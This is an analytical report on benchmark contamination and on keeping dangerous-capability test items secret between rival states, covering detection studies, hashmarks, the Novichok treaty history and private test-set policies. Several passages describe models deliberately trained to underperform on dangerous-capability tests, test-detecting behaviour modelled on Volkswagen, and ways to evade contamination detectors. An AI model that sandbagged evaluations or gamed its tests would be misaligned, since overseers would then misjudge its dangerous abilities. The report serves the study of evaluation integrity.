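Contamination is often an accident, because developers train on text scraped from the web. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets so quickly that developers struggle to keep them out of training data. Unpublished items do not spread this way, so if a testing state found its private items in a rival's model, an accident would be a less likely explanation. However, a developer that routinely trains on its API traffic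 could absorb a test without noticing.

Companies that train toward a test do so deliberately, usually to get a higher score, and they don't need the test items to do it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes models trained on the test items from models trained on similar material, and it repeats an experiment by Lo and Lo that looks for signs of training on similar material. The experiment takes 89 programming tasks from a benchmark and changes their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks but 62.5% of the changed versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder.

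A test of dangerous abilities reverses the incentive to score high. If a high score in pathogen-making would bring trade restrictions or a delayed release, the tested state gains from a low one. Accidental contamination usually raises scores, so it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, and the tested state may face restrictions it didn't deserve. Training the model to score low is worse for the testing state, which then clears a model it would otherwise have restricted.

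A low score may also be easier to arrange than a high one. A model can get a hard item wrong without the knowledge needed to get it right, and the tested state only has to hide the part of the score above the limit. If the limit is 50% and the model's real score is 56%, the state only has to lower the score by six percentage points. In tests of safeguards, the tested state has the usual incentive to raise the score, because it wants its model to refuse as many harmful requests as possible.

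Nearly all published measurements concern inflated scores, because companies compete for high ones. Any conclusion drawn from them about a state that wants a low score is an inference.

### The Volkswagen comparison

Volkswagen's emissions cheating is the best-known case of a manufacturer lowering a measurement that could have brought penalties. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation, the software used signs including vehicle speed and the engine's running time to detect a test, and these signs precisely tracked the federal test procedure. Bucknall and colleagues, who quote the notice, suggest that Volkswagen could not have written such accurate software if it had known the procedure in less detail. That supports keeping at least some of a test's method private, or varying the method between tests.

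The comparison is weaker for a closed model, because its owner controls it throughout the test and could supply a different version even if the test items were secret.

Once testers have downloaded a model with published weights, the developer can't intervene, so any special behaviour during tests must already be in the weights, as Volkswagen's was in its cars' software. The testers can run the model thousands of times under any conditions they like and inspect its internals. This seems to make it the riskiest kind of model for a developer to rig in this way.

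Testers can also measure a car's exhaust on an ordinary road and compare the result with the laboratory figure. They have no equivalent check on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because nobody wants to find out from real use. They could send the same questions to a closed model's public version through ordinary accounts, but that version's safeguards would interfere with the test.

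Bucknall and colleagues give a simpler example of how an owner can exploit knowledge of the method. If the owner knows that the evaluator will measure only the share of true cases a classifier catches, the owner can raise that figure while making other measures worse. Similarly, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals of harmful requests. Adding harmless requests and marking the model down for refusing them fixes this, even if the owner knows about the change.

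### How much exposure changes a score

Finding test items in the training data doesn't show how much they changed the score. Measuring that requires results for the same items with and without exposure, which *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) was designed to provide. Each of its 2,048 tasks gives the model a small database or programming problem, a meaningless key and four possible values. Only a private list shows which value goes with the key, so a model that has never seen the list has to guess and should be right about 25% of the time.

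Singh then trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. One adapter in each pair trained on the answers to half the tasks, and the other on the answers to the remaining half. Each task therefore has a result from an adapter that saw its answer and one from an adapter that didn't, so task difficulty can't explain the difference in accuracy between them. Exposure raised accuracy in both models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and on both kinds of task. The gains averaged 6.3 percentage points and ranged from 3.2 to 10.7. The largest was on database tasks, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 35.7%.

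These gains are fairly small given that each adapter saw every answer 64 times, in two formats. They also depend on settings, including adapter strength, that Singh fixed separately for each combination of model and task, so 6.3 points is not a general rate. Singh used only one adapter for each half of the tasks, and the margins of error leave out chance differences between training runs. Singh also cautions that the experiment measures the effect of controlled exposure to test answers late in training, not accidental exposure through web data. That matters less here, because a state training toward a test would presumably do it on purpose and late.

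In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The same number of copies raised larger models' scores more.

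The models were reciting memorized solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, like those of models that had not seen the test. When the researchers made the models' word choice more random, heavily contaminated models lost up to 40 times as much of their score as they kept. These models also had more trouble with long solutions, and training on more fresh text weakened the effect of contamination.

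After training on even a single copy, most of the models predicted the official solutions better than the researchers projected for any amount of clean training, but their scores barely changed. Exposure can therefore leave a statistical trace without inflating the score, so a tester who finds the trace still has to show that the exposure affected the score.

The largest of these models had 344 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and none could do competition mathematics without having seen the problems. A leading model that already partly knows an answer might need far fewer copies to learn it. The results show how the effect behaves in one setting, and Schaeffer and colleagues say the thresholds may change with scale.

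Rewording removed the whole gain in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment but very little of it in *LeakScale*, where reworded tasks still showed gains of 3.2 to 10.3 points. Gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained even after Singh renamed the database columns and data fields. Rewording probably had less effect in *LeakScale* because the reworded tasks kept the same key and the model had to remember only one value, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a whole solution.

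This suggests that rewording protects test items when the model has memorised text, but not when it has learned a fact. Many cyber tasks are probably closer to *LeakScale*. Once a model has learned which part of a program contains the flaw, rewording the instructions won't make the flaw hard to find again.

### Test questions inside four Chinese models

The four Chinese base models that recited HumanEval problems also recited other public tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts an item as leaked only if the model writes out the complete question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together, without having them in its input. The comparison ignores differences in capitalization and spacing but accepts no paraphrases. In programming tests, a working solution that differs from the reference answer does not count.

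The table gives the share of items each model recited in six of the 20 benchmarks, and then its average score over all 20. The last row gives that average with every recited item marked wrong.

| | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Tencent Hy3-preview | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| HumanEval+ (revised edition) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
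| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (paired sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Average score | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average, recited items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the adjusted average. But the adjustment is harsh, because it assumes that the model would have failed every item it could recite. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7%, which mostly reflects how much of the test it recited. Its real programming ability is surely higher than that, but the method cannot measure it.

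The strict rule makes false positives unlikely except on WinoGrande. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having read it. All four models reproduced about the same share of WinoGrande, including the two with few matches on other tests.

The rule probably also misses a good deal. HumanEval+ contains revised versions of the HumanEval problems, yet ERNIE's rate falls from 96.3% on HumanEval to 6.1% on HumanEval+, presumably because the model had learned the older text.

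The tests were all public, and the matches also can't show how the items got into the training data or whether anyone put them there on purpose. A testing state can learn from these results that a model can absorb nearly all of a test, including the answers, and look like the best of its group until somebody runs a special check.

### Why detectors miss contamination

Few models recite whole test items as ERNIE did, and testers seldom see the training data, so most detection methods look for weaker traces. A common method is to check whether the model assigns higher probability to the suspected items than to similar items it can't have seen.

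Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three leading methods for detecting whether a model has trained on a benchmark. Across 25 models, the methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 checks, or 60%. One method worked well when it had unseen items from the same source as the suspected ones, but raised false alarms when the two sets differed in other ways. Another needed more text than a normal benchmark contains. The third could not identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still the best evidence. That is sensible advice for a cooperative developer, but a hostile state would supply the records itself and could falsify them.

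Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated several of these models and then ran existing detectors on them. The average score of one model with 8 billion weights rose from 48.4% to 60.1% across six benchmarks, yet almost all the detectors did about as well as guessing. The contaminated models had also become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, which left little difference between seen and unseen questions to detect. For the same reason, some of the 12-point gain may be real learning.

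Two newer detectors do better. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that earlier methods are close to guessing when contamination enters during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. Its method improves on them by up to 30% on a standard measure of accuracy. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's internal activity changes from layer to layer, and also outperforms methods that rely on the output. A testing state could use *LaRA* on published weights but not through an ordinary API. A hostile developer can also read both papers and could check its model against these detectors before handing it over.

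Translation can make leaked test content harder to detect, which matters for the US and China in particular. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. All four then did better on the English original, and the largest gain was from 57.7% to 69.0%. Two detectors that examined only English mostly missed the contamination. A Chinese developer could have a Chinese translation of an American test in its training data without intending to cheat, and an English-only check might not find it.

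Even a detector that works may need more items than the test has. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest leak that a check should find 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Here α is the share of test items that leaked, m is the number of items, and e is the detector's strength, meaning the gap between its average readings on seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. With 200 items and a detector strength of 0.5, α is about 35%, or 70 items. If only 30 items had leaked, the check would miss the leak about seven times in ten.

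That assumes the testers know the average reading for unseen items exactly. If they must estimate it from another 200 clean items, α rises to about 50%. The formula is only a rough guide, because its recommended sample sizes failed in all nine cases where Shihab and colleagues tried them directly. Their main point is that a result of "no evidence of contamination" could mean either that the model is clean or that the check was too small to find anything, so testers should state in advance how large a leak they could detect.

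A clean result can also go out of date quickly, because the developer can train the next version on the test the day after the check. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that all these methods look for past contamination and cannot certify that a model will stay clean.

### Comparing exposed items with fresh ones

Testers can check whether the model does better on items its owner has seen, without finding out what the training data contained. They need a set of exposed items and a set of fresh ones of equal difficulty, which they could get by writing all the items together and choosing at random which to hold back.

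Suppose each set has 200 items, and the model gets 70% of the exposed ones right and 60% of the fresh ones. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.60 × 0.40/200) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points. The ten-point gap is therefore about 2.1 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 3.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from just under one point to about 19.

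A gap like this would justify a closer look, but it is weak evidence for accusing another government of cheating. Testers who use the usual 5% threshold and check 20 honest models should expect one false alarm. With 200 items in each set, they would also miss a true gap of ten points about 44% of the time.

Smaller effects are much harder to prove. A gap of six points, roughly the average in *LeakScale*, is only 1.2 standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the testers would need about 1,000 items in each set, and few governments could get that many good questions on pathogens or industrial control systems. Running each of 200 items ten times doesn't give the testers 2,000 observations because, as Shihab and colleagues stress, repeated answers to one item count as a single observation.

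The same comparison of exposed and fresh items also works for detecting training toward a low score, except that the model then scores lower on the exposed items. But if a model deliberately underperforms on a whole subject, it will score low on the fresh items too, and the comparison won't reveal the underperformance.

Even a large, statistically solid gap can have an innocent cause:

- The exposed items may have been easier all along, or may cover different topics. This is the problem that gave Zarzecki and colleagues their false alarms.
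- Fresh items may contain more mistakes, because fewer people have tried them.
- Fresh items may depend on recent events or software that the model's training data didn't cover.
- The harness or scorer may have changed between the two sets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used harness was marking about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions wrong.
- The items may have reached the training data by accident, in which case the score is inflated but nobody cheated.

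A model may also do worse on exposed items than on fresh ones for an innocent reason. A developer that reads a dangerous test item may add a safeguard against it, as a responsible developer should. The model then refuses the exposed items and answers the fresh ones, as it might if the developer were hiding an ability. Testing a version without safeguards would help to distinguish these two explanations, provided the tested state hands over a genuine one.

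Testers can rule out some of the other explanations by giving both sets to a model that can't have seen either, such as one finished before the items existed. If that model shows the same gap, the two sets probably differ in difficulty. If it doesn't, contamination becomes more likely, although an old model may be too weak to show reliably how hard the items are for a new one.

The testing state can judge how capable the model is without settling any of this. If the fresh items are sound and the test draws out the model's full ability, the 60% score on those items is the better estimate, give or take seven points. Comparing the two scores matters mainly if the state wants to accuse somebody. But if the test ran through the owner's API, the fresh items are now exposed too, and the next test will need new ones.

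## Test questions that are dangerous or classified

When the tested state sees an ordinary test question, the testers can write a new one. That doesn't undo the damage if the reader learned from the question how to make a weapon, how to break into a computer, or what a foreign government secretly knows.

### How an item can do harm

The answer key is often the dangerous part of a test. Scoring requires correct answers, and enough correct answers about a weapon amount to a manual. Bricman (2023) points out in *Hashmarks* that publishing a conventional benchmark on bioterrorism would mean publishing a reference work on the subject.

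A question can also be dangerous without its answer. Suppose a weapons process has ten steps, nine of which any trained chemist could manage. If a test has one question on each of those nine steps and 30 on the tenth, its readers learn that the tenth is the bottleneck. Detailed wording also gives away information, because a question about how to avoid a particular failure reveals that the failure happens.

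A cybersecurity test question may contain an unpublished software flaw. Such a flaw makes a good test because no model can have learned about it from public text. But a tested state that receives the question can use the flaw to attack anyone who runs the software. It can also fix the flaw in its own systems, and the testing state's spies would then lose a way into those systems if they were using the same flaw.

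Other questions are based on classified facts. A question about an unusual way of producing some material may not help a terrorist, but it shows that somebody in the testing state's government knows the method. If the tested state invented that method and kept it secret, it will start looking for the leak.

Some of these dangers fade. A software flaw does much less harm once users have installed a fix, but a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous for as long as people can follow it.

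### Why the best test may be impossible to run

Three claims make it hard to test a rival's model for dangerous abilities:

1. The best test of a dangerous ability uses real dangerous knowledge.
2. The tested state must not receive that knowledge.
3. The model runs where the tested state can read whatever the testers send it.

If all three are true, the testers cannot run the best test without handing over the knowledge. They have to either make one of the claims false or settle for a weaker test.

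The claim about where the model runs is false for models with published weights, because testers can run them on their own machines. Since most leading American models are closed, the dilemma is worse for Beijing than for Washington.

For a closed model, sealed hardware might keep the test questions from the owner, and a few pilots have tried this. But if only an agreed total score can leave the hardware, experts cannot read the model's answers, which rules out tests that need human judgement, such as deciding whether a long laboratory plan would work.

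### Harmless substitutes

Testers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a test by using proxy questions, which ask about something harmless that takes similar skill. A biology test might ask about growing a harmless microbe instead of a dangerous one. A cyber test might use a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed, or a flaw planted in a program written for the test.

Testers who use a proxy have to infer a dangerous ability from a harmless one, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. If a developer removed dangerous material from the training data, its model could do well on questions about harmless microbes but poorly on questions about dangerous ones, so the proxy would make it look more dangerous than it is. If a state trained a model on its own weapons research, the proxy could miss what the model had learned, and this is probably the case a testing state most wants to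 catch. In cyber tests, the model's training data may already describe a repaired flaw used as a proxy, and a program written for the test may be simpler than real software.

Testers could also test the component skills of a dangerous task separately. In the ten-step example, they could write harmless items for the nine ordinary steps and leave out the bottleneck. Suppose the model succeeds at each of the nine 95% of the time. If success at one step doesn't affect the next, it would complete all nine about 63% of the time (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). Its chance of completing the whole process could then be anywhere from zero to 63%, depending on its chance at the missing step, so the testers still wouldn't know whether the model is dangerous. They also wouldn't have seen whether it can combine the steps or recover from an early mistake.

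Testers can check whether harmless proxy questions are useful by giving them to experts. Suppose people who have worked on the real problem in a government laboratory score 80%, while other good biologists score 50%. The questions then measure some of the specialists' knowledge, and the testers can see which group the model resembles. But a person who scores like a specialist has usually had a specialist's training, including the dangerous parts. A model may have read only the harmless material, so the same score is weaker evidence that it has the dangerous knowledge.

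Experts can also replace the answer key. They ask the model a general question and judge its reply from what they know, so nobody has to write down the dangerous answer. This is slower and less consistent than automatic scoring, and an expert who asks a specific follow-up question may reveal part of that answer to the model's developer.

Harmless tests are probably most useful for deciding which models to test with dangerous questions. A model that fails at basic laboratory planning is unlikely to succeed at a dangerous version of the task, so the testers don't need to expose their most sensitive questions. Between rivals, this works only if the tested state hasn't trained the model to fail the harmless test.

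### What the tested state may already know

The testing state could also choose to share the knowledge with the tested state. A rival with its own weapons programme might learn nothing from the answer key. But the testing state seldom knows exactly what its rival knows, and it can't take the information back if it guesses wrong. The developer may also be a private company whose staff have never had access to military secrets, and each extra person who sees the answers could pass them on.

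If a test item contains an unknown software flaw, the testers could report the flaw to the software's maker immediately after the test. The tested state would then have only a short time to exploit it. The testing state would lose any intelligence use of the flaw and could not reuse the item to test whether a model can find unknown flaws.

Withholding the answer key from the tested state reduces the danger for all kinds of item. That state then receives only the questions and its own model's answers, unless the testers reveal the key by reporting a result for each item. If a model produces 20 different procedures and only one would work, its owner gains a great deal by learning which one passed, so testers should report only totals for items like these.

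### Publishing the answers as hashes

Bricman proposes the hashmark, a benchmark that anyone can use but whose answers appear only as hashes. It is meant to let people check what a model knows without teaching them anything new. Websites handle passwords similarly, storing a hash of each password and comparing it with the hash of whatever the user types.

1. Several experts write questions with short answers. They hash each answer together with its question, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
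2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they are confident about and hash those answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or for which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

A developer can put the questions to its model, hash the replies and count how many match the hashed correct answers. The auditor can check that the experts agree on the answers without reading them, so no one person has all the answers.

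A reply has to match the hashed answer exactly, so Bricman recommends questions with a single unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. This restricts what a hashmark can measure. A model that can name a substance may be no help to someone trying to make it, and a sound procedure worded differently from the hashed answer won't match it.

Short answers are also easy to guess. An attacker can find the answer to a yes/no question by hashing both words, and can find a chemical's name by hashing a list of likely names. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function, set so that one core of an ordinary processor can compute about one hash per minute. Because each hash includes the question, an attacker also has to start again for every question.

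At that rate, checking 10,000 candidate names for one question takes a week on one core. A government with 10,000 cores could do it in a minute, and could check 200 such questions in under three and a half hours. Slow hashing would therefore hardly delay a rival state, though it may discourage an amateur.

A language model can shorten an attacker's list of guesses. If it answers correctly only once in 100 attempts, the attacker can hash all 100 replies in under two hours on one core and see which one matches. Bricman argues that such a model already had the knowledge to a limited extent. That is fair, but the attacker also learns from the match which reply to believe, and this may be the information they lacked.

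The questions stay readable, so they could draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman calls this an attention hazard and cites al-Qaeda, which said it became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said such weapons were easy to produce. Hiding the answers may make the subject even more tempting.

One remedy is to mix in many less sensitive questions, but this makes the score somewhat less meaningful. If only 10% of the items concern serious dangers, a model could score 90% while missing all of them, or 10% by getting only those right. Bricman considers both outcomes extremely unlikely. Testers who kept the key could avoid the problem by scoring the serious items separately.

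The bigger problem for rival states is that nothing in the procedure makes a model answer truthfully or a developer report its real score. A tested state that wanted a low score could announce a false one. Bricman accepts that a hashmark helps only those who want to know what their own models can do.

Hashes could still be useful if the testing state kept the answers and used a hash only to prove to a referee that it hadn't changed the answer key. This hash could include a long secret random number, which would make guessing the answers from it infeasible. A hashmark can't use a secret number, because everyone has to be able to compute the hashes.

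### The silence about Novichoks

Chemical weapons inspectors had a similar problem for decades. Laboratories identify a poison in a sample by comparing their measurements with reference data on known substances, so a government that shares reference data on a secret nerve agent also reveals information about the agent.

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union began developing in the 1970s, according to former Soviet weapons scientists. Russia denies having researched or produced them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, includes lists of chemicals, called schedules, that its members must declare and open to inspection. The schedules did not include Novichoks. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) says that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not raise them in the treaty talks, because they feared that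 doing so would expose their sources and methods and that publicity would help the agents spread.

These motives are plausible, but there is little public evidence, and Costanzi and Koblentz cite no document for them. Koblentz is also the expert quoted in Stone's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, which reports that the US government classified the agents as top secret for years. Koblentz says there that governments also worried that listing the agents would force them to regulate the ingredients, which could have hampered the chemical industry.

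The silence itself is better documented. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published structures for the agents in a book. In April 2009, American delegates were about to attend a meeting of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods. In a leaked cable, *Australia Group* (2009), the US State Department instructed them to avoid any substantive discussion of the book. If somebody raised it, they should express a lack of familiarity, suggest leaving the matter to experts in capitals, and report the conversation. The cable gives no reason for these instructions.

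Even after the book came out, officials could still protect information by not discussing it. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the published structures were inconsistent and that no available information could verify them. An official who discussed the book might have confirmed which structures were right. A test item could do the same if it showed which of several public rumours a government believed.

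The lack of data also left the treaty's experts poorly prepared. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, considered the agents in 2011 and 2018, but according to Kelle, they had no verifiable information either time. In 2018, the gaps included toxicity, medical treatment and methods of detection.

By then, somebody had used a Novichok to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed that the chemical from Salisbury matched the one Britain had identified.

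The US, Canada and the Netherlands proposed in October 2018 to add two families of Novichoks to the strictest schedule, and Russia followed with its own proposal the next month. After a year of objections and revisions, the convention's members adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. The OPCW later added reference data on some of the new entries to its laboratory database. Western governments had kept quiet about Novichoks for more than two decades, and changed course within months of an attack, when less about the agents was still secret.

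Using Novichoks as weapons had been illegal all along, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people, whether or not a schedule lists it. Two states could similarly agree not to release AI models that substantially help people make pathogens, without naming any pathogen in the agreement. They would still need specific questions to check compliance, as the OPCW's laboratories needed specific data.

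A detailed public list also lets people see what it leaves out. In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Kelle reports that the OPCW found a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules, though its structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals. This doesn't show that anyone designed the agent to avoid the list, but a developer that knew exactly which topics a test covered could look for gaps.

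Western governments probably kept the chemistry secret to prevent other states and terrorists from obtaining the agents, and to stop Russia from learning how much the West knew. They can hardly have been hiding the chemistry itself from Russia, where the main Soviet chemical weapons research centre was located. A state testing a rival's AI model could likewise have good reasons to withhold a question whose answer the rival already knows.

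### A classified test in Washington

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House's June executive order behind the classified cyber benchmark, gave several agencies 60 days to develop the process and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

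The order creates a classified process only for cyber abilities, not for biological or chemical ones. It also doesn't specify where the models should run. To keep classified questions out of a developer's API logs, the evaluators would presumably need either to run the weights on government machines or to work with company staff who have security clearances. Both arrangements would be hard to extend to a closed Chinese model, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to give its weights to an American intelligence agency, and its staff won't get American clearances.

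The White House met its 1 August deadline for a framework for testing AI models but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

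In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that a model's own developers may not learn how it scored if they lack clearance, and that outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the threshold consistently. Developers who don't know what their model did wrong will struggle to fix it. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that critics had gone to court over the framework by early September.

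Export controls suggest a compromise. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the US government has for decades published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or capabilities, to tell developers whether they face a review. A screen based on computing power would reveal nothing about the test items. A published capability threshold is riskier between rivals, because a state that wants its model to pass would know how far to lower the model's score.

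The order does not provide for sharing the benchmark with allies. Altman told Axios that working closely with safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important, but British evaluators would need American permission to use the classified items, and without it they would have to write their own. If the two countries' secret tests then gave different results for the same model, neither country could tell whether the difference came from the model or the test items without showing the other some of its questions.

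For now, the framework seems to apply only to American models. Semafor cites a Politico report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers. The NSA may have wider ambitions, since DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that it wants access to all AI models. The agency could already run the classified items on Chinese models with published weights.

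## Private test sets and how well they have held

Governments say little about their classified tests, so the best available evidence of how long a test stays secret once it is in use comes from companies and nonprofit groups that keep their test items secret. Some of them publish their rules and admit when something has gone wrong.

### Who has seen the items

Anyone can read a public test set. A private set is unpublished, and no owner of a tested model has seen its items. A semi-private set is also unpublished, but testers have sent its items to models through the owners' APIs, so the owners may have recorded them.

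A private test set becomes semi-private the first time testers send it through the model owner's API, because they can't confirm that the owner didn't keep a copy. Later runs add little exposure, since the owner needs only one copy. If testers run the items on downloaded weights, the set stays private as long as their machines are secure.

A test set can be semi-private for one model owner and private for another. If American testers send 200 items only through OpenAI's API, OpenAI may have a copy, but the items are still private in a test of DeepSeek's models unless someone at OpenAI passes them on or a Chinese intelligence service steals the logs. A government that tries out its items on its own country's closed models therefore takes a small risk with its later tests of foreign models.

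### ARC Prize's rules

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, the model sees grids of coloured squares that change according to some rule, and has to apply the rule to a new grid. The third version is interactive, like a simple video game.

ARC Prize has public, semi-private and private test sets. ARC-AGI-2, the second version of its benchmark, has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, calls the private set "theoretically free from leakage". ARC Prize uses that set for a Kaggle contest in which contestants submit programs. In 2024 it also opened a second leaderboard, which allowed programs to use the internet and commercial models. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* explains that this leaderboard used 100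 semi-private tasks to prevent leaks from the private set.

The drawback is that the most capable models are never tested on the tasks best protected from leaks. Companies that sell access to closed models won't give the models themselves to a contest, so ARC Prize tests the leading closed models on semi-private tasks.

ARC Prize's current policy limits that exposure. It chooses which models to test and accepts only public models from sources it trusts. It requires a commercial API to bring in more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with that many paying customers needs models that are good at more than tests. Every provider must agree to zero data retention. ARC Prize also turns off web search, because a model's search query could put a semi-private task on the web. It tells companies not to expect repeated tests to help them improve a model. Its sponsors, which include AI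 companies, get no special access to the hidden tasks. If ARC Prize concludes that somebody has targeted those tasks, it can remove the results and ban the offender permanently.

ARC Prize acknowledges the possibility of "limited leakage over time" despite these measures, and releases a new version of the test about once a year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can easily train on the public ones, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

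The gap could also narrow because a model scores nearly perfectly on both sets. The comparison would miss a model that deliberately fails at this whole kind of puzzle.

ARC Prize uses a stricter version of this comparison for programs that outsiders submit. It accepts a new score on ARC-AGI-2 only if the public and semi-private scores are within three percentage points. Each set has 120 tasks, so if both were random draws from one pool, a legitimate program that could solve half the pool would miss the margin by chance nearly two-thirds of the time. ARC Prize matches the two sets for difficulty, which reduces the role of chance, but the check probably still rejects some legitimate programs.

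I would be cautious about copying these rules for rival states.

Most of them work because companies want customers and a place on the leaderboard. A state whose model is being tested for dangerous abilities may want neither. If the test can only lead to penalties, the state might welcome a ban from future tests.

### AILuminate's unused prompts

MLCommons follows a stricter rule for part of AILuminate, its set of safety tests. It keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed, according to Trask and colleagues. Running a prompt even on downloaded weights would remove it from the reserve, although the prompt would still be private. The reserve covers weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and MLCommons has used prompts from it in a test inside sealed hardware.

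The rule is easy to apply because MLCommons only has to record whether anyone has used a prompt, not judge whether a model's owner kept its word. But it also prevents anyone from trying the prompts out first. Testers normally run new items on a few models to find confusing wording and items that every model gets right. With reserve prompts, they discover these problems during the real test.

The people who wrote and checked the reserve prompts could still have leaked them by pasting a draft into a chatbot. There is no public sign that the reserve has leaked, but it has had few chances to leak because nobody uses its prompts.

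### Keeping items off Chinese developers' servers

Some evaluators avoid Chinese developers' own APIs. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run WeirdML, a private machine-learning test, says evaluators may send their items to these companies, under zero data retention, "to protect their private data". It says WeirdML, METR and Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, all take this precaution.

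That account is first-hand for WeirdML but not for METR or ARC Prize. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) confirms that METR tested the model on another company's machines, but doesn't give a reason. ARC Prize says it rarely verifies outside submissions that send data to an "untrusted API", without mentioning China. Its policy for open-source models is to look for another host only when the developer doesn't offer an API. There seems to be no public case of an evaluator refusing to test a Chinese model to protect its test items.

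Running the model on a third party's servers keeps the test items from the developer, but the third party can read them, so a government would do better to run the weights itself.

Another host may also run the model badly. *How far behind are open models* warns that bugs can slightly lower a model's scores and that testers may not notice. In a test for dangerous abilities, such a bug would make the model look safer than it is. Comparing results from several hosts often helps, and testers could do that with public items.

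The same analysis contains some indirect evidence that private tests hold up better than public ones. Across 17 benchmarks, the best open models were about 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private tests, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One would expect this difference if developers of open models had trained toward the public tests or had failed to filter them out of their training data.

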